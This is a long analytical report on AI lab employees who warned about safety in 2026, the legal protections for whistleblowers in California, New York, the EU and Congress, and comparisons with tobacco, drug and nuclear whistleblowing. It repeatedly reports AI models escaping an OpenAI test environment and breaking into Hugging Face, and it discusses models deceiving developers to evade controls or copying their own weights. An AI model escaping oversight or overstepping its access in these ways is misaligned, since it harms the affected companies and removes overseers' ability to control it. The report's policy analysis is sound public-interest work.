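On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pre-training, the main stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Anthropic's founders had themselves left OpenAI in 2021 to build a more cautious company.

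His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). He predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and said that some people developing AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. He published no internal documents. His job let him see clearly how quickly models were improving, but he probably had less direct knowledge of how well other teams' safeguards worked.

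Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that two of Coxon's colleagues still at Anthropic supported part of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that developers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and that more senior employees were more worried. But Hubinger thought Anthropic was "trying its best", so he did not share Coxon's judgement that it was behaving irresponsibly.

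Hubinger and Marks still had access to current research, which Coxon would soon lose. Their support makes it harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee. It is less clear how much they risked by speaking, because Anthropic's leaders often say publicly that AI could be catastrophic.

### David Robinson and the October dismissals

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. In three and a half years he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. On 3 October he explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but wrote that OpenAI was not being careful enough "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

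Robinson criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing models, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face breach as an example. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

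Robinson's argument is easier to assess than Coxon's because it concerns how a company works now. A reviewer with access to OpenAI could check how long staff had for safety tests before each of the 12 launches, and how often managers overruled them. In an NPR interview (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*), Robinson also blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, which makes it harder for a legislator to know what to write into a bill.

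OpenAI had dismissed three other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, days earlier. Early reports said the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that OpenAI had allowed to examine its internal records on the breach.

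The three described their dismissals in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. Korbak said he heard only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that he received no details and nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access.

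OpenAI said that all three had repeatedly broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside group. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, argued that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that it mattered greatly what kind of information the three had supposedly mishandled. OpenAI had not disclosed what kind it was. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule mainly against people who annoy it. To test that, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules.

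### What the warnings contained

The table separates what each person or group revealed from what they judged and predicted. "Documents" means records that they made public.

| Who | Facts disclosed | Expert judgement | Forecast | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Exit terms; loss of safety staff | The race to AGI is reckless | OpenAI would not act responsibly near AGI | The contract became public |
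| Adler, 2025 | Little new | No lab has solved alignment | Racing makes a solution in time less likely | None |
| Beiermeister, 2026 | None in public | Objected to the adult mode and child safeguards | None in public | None |
| Sharma, 2026 | Pressure to compromise on values | Several crises are connected | The world is in peril | None |
| Hitzig, 2026 | Little new | Advertising creates bad incentives | OpenAI will break its promises on adverts | None |
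| July signatories, 2026 | None | The world lacks tools to slow AI | AI may outrun human control | Their statement only |
| Coxon, 2026 | What colleagues privately believe | Neither company is responsible | Superhuman systems soon | None |
| Robinson, 2026 | The pace of launches | Trial and error is no longer safe enough | Failures will get bigger | None |
| Balesni, Korbak and Wang, 2026 | Reasons given for their dismissal | OpenAI should keep outside evaluators | OpenAI may cut ties with METR | Their own letter |

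Apart from Kokotajlo's contract, little that people leaving AI labs have revealed resembles Merrell Williams's tobacco papers or Dinesh Thakur's data from Ranbaxy. The most important facts of 2026, about the escaped models, came from the companies and Hugging Face, and then from the report by METR and Redwood Research. The departing employees mainly told the public how to interpret those facts.

### Reactions in Washington

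Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns the day after the post and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later that month. The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to a November 2026 Reason magazine article, "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI". Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar made his priority for the next Congress a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

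Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on a bill to set up a federal programme that would assess and monitor AI systems. They had introduced the bill together in September 2025, a year before Coxon resigned. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) therefore overstated the effect of his letter by crediting it with uniting senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind the same legislation, which it said a decade of hearings had not done. Referring to the hacks, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, as quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

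Solender reported more cautiously that warnings from several current and former employees had "breathed new life" into existing proposals, including a bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. The renewed interest did not lead to a new law. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing about AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the November elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". In early October, however, the White House set up a task force to examine the risks of AI within 120 days, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported (וייזברג, 2026, *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*).

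The speaker of New York City Council asked Coxon to testify on 5 October as the council considered a package of AI safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

### What the companies changed

After the summer's escapes, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some tests and some training while they investigated. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the prototype involved. But it told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

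On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Of the companies' promises, this one most closely matches the departing employees' concerns, but the dismissals three weeks later made people doubt it. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluation and agreed with the recommendations in the dismissed researchers' letter.

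In the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had failed the company's own safety tests. On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

### How much credit do the warnings deserve?

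The 2024 change to OpenAI's contracts easily passes the causal test. It is much harder to tell what caused what in 2026, because many things that could have alarmed a senator or a chief executive happened within about ten weeks.

Officials knew about the danger before Coxon resigned. OpenAI had disclosed the breach in July, and before that the Trump administration had suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Executives were also calling for restraint, so politicians already had insiders to quote. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

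NPR reports that the Hugging Face breach contributed to Coxon's resignation, so counting the two as separate reasons for the reaction in Congress partly counts the breach twice. The same problem arose with the nuclear engineers and the Browns Ferry fire.

Adler's warning about racing in January 2025 was much like Coxon's, and Sharma's letter in February 2026 was at least as dramatic, but neither set off anything like September's flurry of bills. Between February and September, models broke into a real company. This rough comparison suggests that the hacks made legislators ready to listen. But Coxon's warning also differed from the earlier ones because Coxon accused two companies by name and serving colleagues backed parts of it.

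The records tie Coxon to a few decisions. Sanders, who had called for AI regulation before, cited "the very people building this technology" when he promised his bill, and the New York council speaker asked for Coxon personally. Otherwise, he most likely affected the timing and the amount of attention. It is hard to find any company decision on training or releases that depended on him, or on Robinson, whose essay came after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

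### The sceptics' case

Some sceptics suspect that talk of extinction is advertising, because it implies that the companies' products are very powerful. The timing gave them grounds, since in September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Coxon denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt". The charge is more plausible against executives than against people who resign and accuse their employer of gambling with lives, because few companies would want that accusation made before a share sale.

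Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wants stricter rules, pointed out that technology firms often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. If he is right, the public should discount what executives say about wanting regulation, but departing employees' complaint that commercial pressure wins would look stronger.

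Others question the motives of the people who leave. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, quotes commenters who proposed that anyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how much they have cashed out. One remarked that people find their moral compass once their grandchildren no longer need to work. Disclosure would be a reasonable custom. But wealth explains why someone can afford to speak, and has little bearing on whether they are right. Anyone who still holds shares would probably also lose money if Congress banned the company's main product.

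The objection that the predictions cannot be tested is more serious. Suppose one expert puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at 10%, and another puts it at 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe are 90% likely if the first is right and 99% likely if the second is. An observer who began by trusting them equally would, after ten safe years, still give the first expert a probability of

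0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%.

A decade of evidence would hardly have changed the observer's view, and if the catastrophe happened, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Hubinger's figure isn't necessarily based on secret knowledge. In a 2022 survey, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI with similarly terrible results, although the question set no ten-year limit.

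The best reply to this objection is that many of the warnings also contain claims about the present. Researchers can test whether any lab has a reliable method of alignment, and Pachocki and Marks, who still work at the labs, agree with Adler that none does. The claim that models can escape from a test environment was a forecast until the summer of 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objects that the United States cannot pause because China won't. His objection is about the remedy, and it could be correct even if everything Coxon said about the danger is true.

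## What protects AI lab employees who raise safety concerns today?

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report illegal conduct, but much of what AI lab employees fear is legal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the models that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026. If an employee had seen the danger beforehand and told a government body, it is unclear whether any law would have protected them, because a weak test environment isn't usually illegal.

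Employees of a lab that sells to the federal government may be protected even when the danger they report breaks no law, because the whistleblower law for federal contractors' staff also covers such dangers. But a court might hesitate to apply that law to a research prototype that no agency has bought. For employees of other labs, protection depends mainly on where they work.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have more duties. In January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was known to be large, according to the Institute for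 Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A lab that builds an equally capable model with less computing can fall outside the Act, leaving its staff without the Act's protections.

Any employee of a frontier developer can report a violation of SB 53, which turns some of the industry's voluntary promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. An employee who knows that managers skipped a test promised in the framework can therefore report a checkable violation to the state's Attorney General. Someone in David Robinson's old job at OpenAI could do the same if they found that a published safety report was misleading.

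A smaller group, called covered employees, may also report dangers even when no law has been broken. They are the employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This definition might cover a few members of the safety team, or it might include everyone who works on information security. The Institute expects that courts may have to decide.

The danger must also be very large. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces the definition of a catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

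- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out some serious hazards. A model that threatened 49 people would not qualify, and neither would one likely to kill hundreds of people in separate incidents. A cyberattack that a human directed would not count either, however large. The Institute worries that employees will stay silent because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk reaches the threshold.

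Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* lists loss of control of a model as one such incident, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. No one has reported any injury from the July escape, so it would probably not qualify on that basis. It might qualify as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. An employee who reported the company for concealing such an escape would need to reasonably believe that the company had a duty to disclose it.

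According to the Act's text, published by FindLaw, covered employees can take a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The developer may not use a contract to stop them. The list does not include journalists or the public, so the Act would not cover the social media posts and newspaper essays in which most departing AI staff have given their warnings.

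Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, they must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and brief officers and directors at least quarterly, except those accused in the report. The monthly updates address a common complaint among whistleblowers that they never hear what happened. Employees must also receive written notice of their rights every year and acknowledge it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

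However, an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, while the ban on retaliation applies only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists. Someone who is sincere but has weak grounds could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the Act if the company fires them.

An employee with a claim can ask a court for damages and an order stopping the retaliation. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the official text of the Act, also lets a successful plaintiff recover legal fees. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, but that is 0.002% of the revenue of even the smallest company that counts as a large developer, so lawsuits are a much bigger deterrent.

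A protected report may still achieve nothing. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, could send an inspector to look at Anna's pump.

### New York

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law, covers dangers that SB 53 does not cover. Since January 2022 it has protected employees who report something they reasonably believe breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It applies to every industry, and a danger to one person can be enough. It also protects former employees and individual contractors. Whistleblowers must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such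 as when the danger is imminent and serious.

Two people doing the same job for the same lab can therefore have different rights. If both believe that a model could kill ten people, the one in New York can report it safely, but the one in San Francisco can do so only if the company has also broken a law.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will require large AI developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. As amended, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will help insiders mainly indirectly, because they will be able to report violations of these duties under section 740.

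### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable models in Europe to test and secure them, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of human control. The law presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office had opened an encrypted, anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, so for about eight months insiders could send the office a warning without being sure the directive covered them. Gitau and colleagues describe the tool as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI.

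The directive still requires a breach, but it accepts a reasonable suspicion that one is very likely to happen. This helps AI employees because the duty to reduce systemic risk is broad. An engineer who thinks a lab is about to release a model without adequate safeguards can argue that the release itself would be the breach. Protection is weaker outside the EU, because each member state carries out the directive through its own law. Someone in a lab's Paris office can go to court if the company retaliates. A researcher in California can use the AI Office's tool, but probably could not rely on European law to get a job back.

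### Proposals in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would be the first federal law written for AI insiders. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. In July 2026 it was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

The evidence that departing insiders influenced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is unusually strong. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an announcement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, gives AI companies' restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as the reason for the bill, and mentions that he wrote to Sam Altman in 2024 about OpenAI's contracts. Those contracts became public because former employees objected to them. So far, the bill has not become law.

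The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports about:

- a violation of federal law in developing, deploying or using AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI, by theft or other means.

Employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or a supervisor. Former employees and independent contractors would have the same rights. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department under the procedure for airline workers, which uses the contributing-factor test. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the employee could seek a jury trial in federal court. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract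 could waive these rights.

The bill allows up to six years to sue, but employees may have to act much sooner, because they must first complain to the Labor Department, and the airline procedure gives only 90 days to do that.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, tried to enact nearly identical protections faster by offering them as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. The Congressional Record for 24 June, on GovInfo, lists the amendment as submitted and ordered to "lie on the table", which means that senators could take it up later but had not adopted it. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December, and Congress had not yet passed it. Even if the negotiators kept the amendment, no employee could rely on it until the bill became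 law.

A third proposal would regulate the labs themselves. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would make top developers publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and tell federal regulators about critical incidents. Each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The draft also includes whistleblower protections.

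These duties could help insiders more than the draft's whistleblower section, because a lab that ignored them would break federal law and its employees would have a violation to report. But for three years the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which could suspend parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. New York's section 740 would probably survive, since it applies to all industries.

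### The critics' amendments

In July 2026 Gitau and colleagues proposed changes to Grassley's bill on behalf of the research group CARMA and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports AI insiders. They want Congress to pass the bill, preferably in a stronger form.

Their main objection is to the words "failure to appropriately respond" in Grassley's bill. The law for federal employees protects anyone who reports a substantial and specific danger, whatever the employer did about it. Under the bill, they argue, a whistleblower would have to show both that the danger existed and that the employer's response was inadequate. A company could point to any response, however cosmetic, and claim that the employee had no protection.

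This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that the response was inadequate. A company that made only a token response might still lose. But read literally, the bill might not protect an employee's first report to her manager, which is the one most likely to get the fault fixed. If an engineer discovers a danger in the morning and tells her manager at noon, the company has not yet had time to respond.

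The bill also does not cover many outside evaluators. It defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work, but labs often give testing organisations access to a model through an unpaid partnership. If a researcher at such an organisation revealed that a lab had reported only its favourable test results, the lab could retaliate by ending the organisation's access, and the researcher would have no protection. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also treat the lab as an employer if a contract lets it influence the evaluator's work.

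Another gap is that the bill protects only reports about federal violations. Congress has passed few rules for AI, so most of the specific duties come from states such as California and New York. Gitau and colleagues accept that it is legally awkward for a federal statute to cover breaches of state law, and they would limit such coverage to state laws about AI.

They also want the bill to mention equity explicitly. Self-reported figures put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, of which 44–57% is equity. Suppose an engineer with half her pay in equity is dismissed and spends two years out of work. Her cash pay was $278,500 a year, so double back pay would be

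2 × 2 × $278,500 = $1,114,000.

Her total lost pay over those two years, including equity, would also be 2 × $557,000 = $1,114,000, so doubling her cash pay would make up for the missing shares even if a court refused to count them. Senior staff whose unvested shares have risen in value face a worse problem, since they could lose several years' salary at once. Gitau and colleagues think current remedies might cover only 20–30% of the real loss. That estimate seems plausible for these senior staff but too pessimistic for the engineer in this example.

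Immigration status can deter employees who would otherwise accept the financial risk of raising concerns. Many lab employees are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so dismissal could force them and their families to leave. The proposed amendment would count withdrawing a visa petition in response to a protected report as retaliation. A worker who credibly showed that this had happened could stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while the complaint was pending. Some people might file weak complaints to gain time, but the government would check documentary evidence first. Protection that came only after the case ended would not help someone who had already been deported.

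Finally, the bill does not protect employees who go to the press. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure, except of classified information, if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. They acknowledge that a direct right to go public would be unprecedented in the United States, although Britain and the European Union already have one with conditions.

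Their other proposals include presuming that punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, as California already does, and fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue per violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $50 million, compared with California's $10,000.

### The case for narrower protection

California lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections and cut the bill's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. Contractors often do safety work for the labs, including red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave), so excluding them left out some of the people most likely to notice a problem.

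The Institute for Law & AI is mostly critical of these limits, but it concedes that reports of dangers that break no law should be better informed if only people responsible for safety can make them. This would help an agency with few AI experts, which could miss a good warning among many speculative ones. However, a person's job is only a rough guide to what they know. An engineer on another team who has seen the test results is better informed than a safety researcher who has not, and the requirement of "reasonable cause to believe" already excludes wild guesses.

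Secrecy is a better reason for caution. A report about how a model escaped might show a hacker how to repeat the attack, and a rival could learn from a leaked training method. Joshua Achiam made a similar point about the October dismissals at OpenAI. Secrecy is a good reason to protect reports to a secure government office before protecting newspaper interviews, but a weak reason to exclude contractors, since they already know the secrets.

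The disputed phrase in Grassley's bill is also defensible, because it gives companies an incentive to fix a danger quickly and discourages employees from going to the government over problems that managers are already repairing. Congress could keep that incentive by treating a prompt repair as evidence that the danger has passed, without making the employee's protection depend on the repair.

### What the labs promise

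A company can give its staff more freedom than the law requires. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, lets staff take concerns to managers, departments such as legal, or an anonymous hotline, and recognises their right to contact government agencies.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. This second promise covers the kind of statement that American law leaves unprotected. Jacob Coxon could accuse Anthropic of irresponsibility without breaking such an agreement. But he would have taken a legal risk if he had published internal documents, because a promise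 not to punish criticism doesn't cancel a duty of confidentiality.

OpenAI dropped its own restrictive exit terms for former staff in 2024, so the two companies now differ less on criticism. Neither gives employees a general right to decide which confidential information to share with outsiders. That right was the issue in the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative is campaigning for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Publication would let job seekers compare employers and let outsiders check whether a company follows its policy. A company can usually change a voluntary policy at any time. In California, however, a large developer that breaks a promise in its published risk framework may be violating SB 53, and any employee could report that.

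### A tester who fears an escape

Suppose Maya tests the cybersecurity skills of a new model at a large frontier developer. She comes to believe that the model could find a flaw in its isolated test environment and reach the internet. Her manager disagrees and wants the tests to continue. The company hasn't broken any law, and nobody has been hurt.

The table shows what would protect her if she warned the government, depending on her relationship with the lab.

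| Rules | Employee | Former employee | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the feared harm is catastrophic | Unclear | No |
| New York's section 740 | Yes | Yes | Yes if the lab hired her personally, otherwise doubtful |
| EU rules | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach | Probably the same if her employer is the lab's contractor |
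| Grassley's bill, if enacted | Probably | Probably | Only if the lab pays her |

Maya works in San Francisco and assesses this sort of risk for a living, so she is almost certainly a covered employee under SB 53. Escape from the developer's control is one of the three kinds of catastrophic incident. Her difficulty is the scale of the harm. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the model will escape, and a 1% chance that an escaped model would cause more than $1 billion in damage. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. SB 53 covers only "material" risks and sets no numerical threshold for them. One in 2,000 is a frightening risk for a single test, but a company's lawyer could call it negligible.

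She would have a stronger case if she first read the company's published framework. If the company promises there that staff will fix known weaknesses in a test environment before using it, her manager's decision may break that promise, and she could report a violation without estimating the number of victims.

In New York, Maya would have to show only that she reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A model that might break into other people's computers is not obviously such a danger, so she should explain which computers it could reach, such as a hospital's. Since she has already told her manager, she has probably done what the law requires before going to a public body.

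In Paris, she would need to connect her fear to the lab's duties. She could argue that running a dangerous test in a weak environment is a failure to reduce systemic risk. The lab might reply that it has not put the prototype on the European market, so those duties do not yet apply.

Grassley's bill would give her two arguments. First, she could cite her manager's refusal to act as evidence that the company failed to respond appropriately to a danger. Second, she could call the weak test environment a security lapse if an escaping model might copy its own weights (the numbers that make it work) to a place where someone else could take them. The second argument would not require her to show that the company had responded badly.

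If Maya had already resigned, New York law, Grassley's bill and the European directive would expressly include her. SB 53 defines covered employees by their current responsibilities and does not mention former employees. A court might still protect her, for instance if the company threatened to enforce a contract she had signed while employed there, but she would need a lawyer's advice before relying on that.

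If she worked for an independent testing organisation, she would have the least protection in California, even though her job was to find this fault. SB 53 would protect neither her report nor her help with a government investigation. The lab could refuse to work with her organisation again, and her employer might ask her to stay quiet to keep its access to the models.

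## Which lessons from older industries carry over to AI labs?

The people who warned about cigarettes, medicines and reactors usually had something concrete to support their warnings. Smokers were already dying, and cigarette makers had hidden their own studies. Drug companies had to follow detailed rules, and a licensing agency with its own engineers oversaw reactors. An employee who warns about an AI lab has little support of this kind, though a few of the differences help the employee.

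### How AI labs differ

| Feature | Older industries | AI labs | Effect on a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Measured deaths from smoking | Mostly forecasts | Weakens it |
| Public position | Cigarette makers denied the danger | Leaders often discuss it | Less to reveal, but harder to dismiss |
| Rules | Detailed for drugs and reactors | Few | Weakens it |
| Regulator | Staff with technical training | No US licensing body | Weakens it, with one advantage |
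| Money at stake | Job and career | Job, career and often valuable shares | Fewer warnings, but probably sincere ones |
| Job market | Varied | A few labs whose staff know one another | Discourages it, but colleagues can vouch for it |
| Secrets | Mostly commercial | Some could help attackers | Weakens public warnings |
| Testing | Often slow | Often fast | Strengthens it |

Victor DeNoble's rat experiments mattered because Philip Morris denied that nicotine was addictive. A researcher who says that AI could kill people doesn't contradict Anthropic's leaders, who say much the same. An AI insider therefore contributes most by showing that a company doesn't do what it says, for instance that managers skipped a test they had promised to run.

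*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring government approval for the most capable AI models, as for aircraft and drugs, gives examples of detailed aviation rules. Once a twin-engine airliner is 400 feet above the runway, it must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%. Its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. An engineer who measures a gradient of 1% can report a violation without having to persuade anyone that the aircraft is dangerous. AI labs mostly choose their own thresholds, so an employee with an equally precise measurement may have no legal limit to compare it with.

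One advantage of having no licensing body for AI is that a new agency would start with no past approvals to defend, unlike the FDA with Vioxx or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with the reactors that Robert Pollard criticised.

Shares in a private lab are hard to sell. Sayidali and colleagues point out that employees often depend on tender offers, share sales that the company controls. A lab may therefore have leverage even over people who fully own their shares. Someone who risks that money to give a warning is probably sincere.

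Beri and Baker argue that people who report problems risk more socially because the AI industry is close-knit. These close ties also make it harder to stay anonymous. The median organisation in Beri and Baker's thirty cases had about 38,000 employees, whereas OpenAI named only 287 contributors to GPT-4 (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). Far fewer people would know about any one test. On the other hand, specialists who know each other's work can judge a warning quickly, as when two serving colleagues backed parts of what Jacob Coxon said about Anthropic.

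The last row of the table is the most encouraging. *Certified Safe* notes that most experiments on a model take much less time than a flight test or a clinical trial. If an employee reports that a model explains how to make a weapon, anyone with the right access can repeat the test, perhaps on the same day. By contrast, the three drug company lawsuits took six years or more to settle, and a lab would have replaced its model many times by then.

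### California's argument from history

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of scholars for advice on regulating the most advanced models. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), drew partly on history.

The tobacco case starts in the 1950s, when good evidence already linked smoking to early death. One 1954 study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. They also lobbied for a single mild one-line warning on the packet and fought stronger ones, including a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones.

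The energy case is closer to AI because the harm was still a forecast. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled future warming with 63–83% accuracy. In 1980 the institute published an optimistic booklet about fossil fuels, six months after an engineer had told its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

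Bommasani and colleagues conclude that companies often know the most about their products' risks and that outsiders must be able to verify what they say. They also argue that governments can act on good forecasts, just as people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. The energy case supports this, but they chose it with hindsight. A study of undisclosed company forecasts that later proved wrong might be less persuasive.

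They don't claim that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. Some reviewers of their draft said that AI companies are more cooperative, because they publish safety reports and invite outside testing. That is a fair objection to comparing them with companies that hid their research, but it is less convincing as an answer to David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI's rush to launch products, since a company can publish an honest safety report and still move too fast.

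The history of tobacco makes a stronger case for insiders than Bommasani and colleagues' report suggests. The report credits lawsuits with bringing the evidence to light. But the industry's most famous line, which the report quotes, "Doubt is our product", was in the papers that Merrell Williams copied, and those reached Congress four years before the 1998 settlement.

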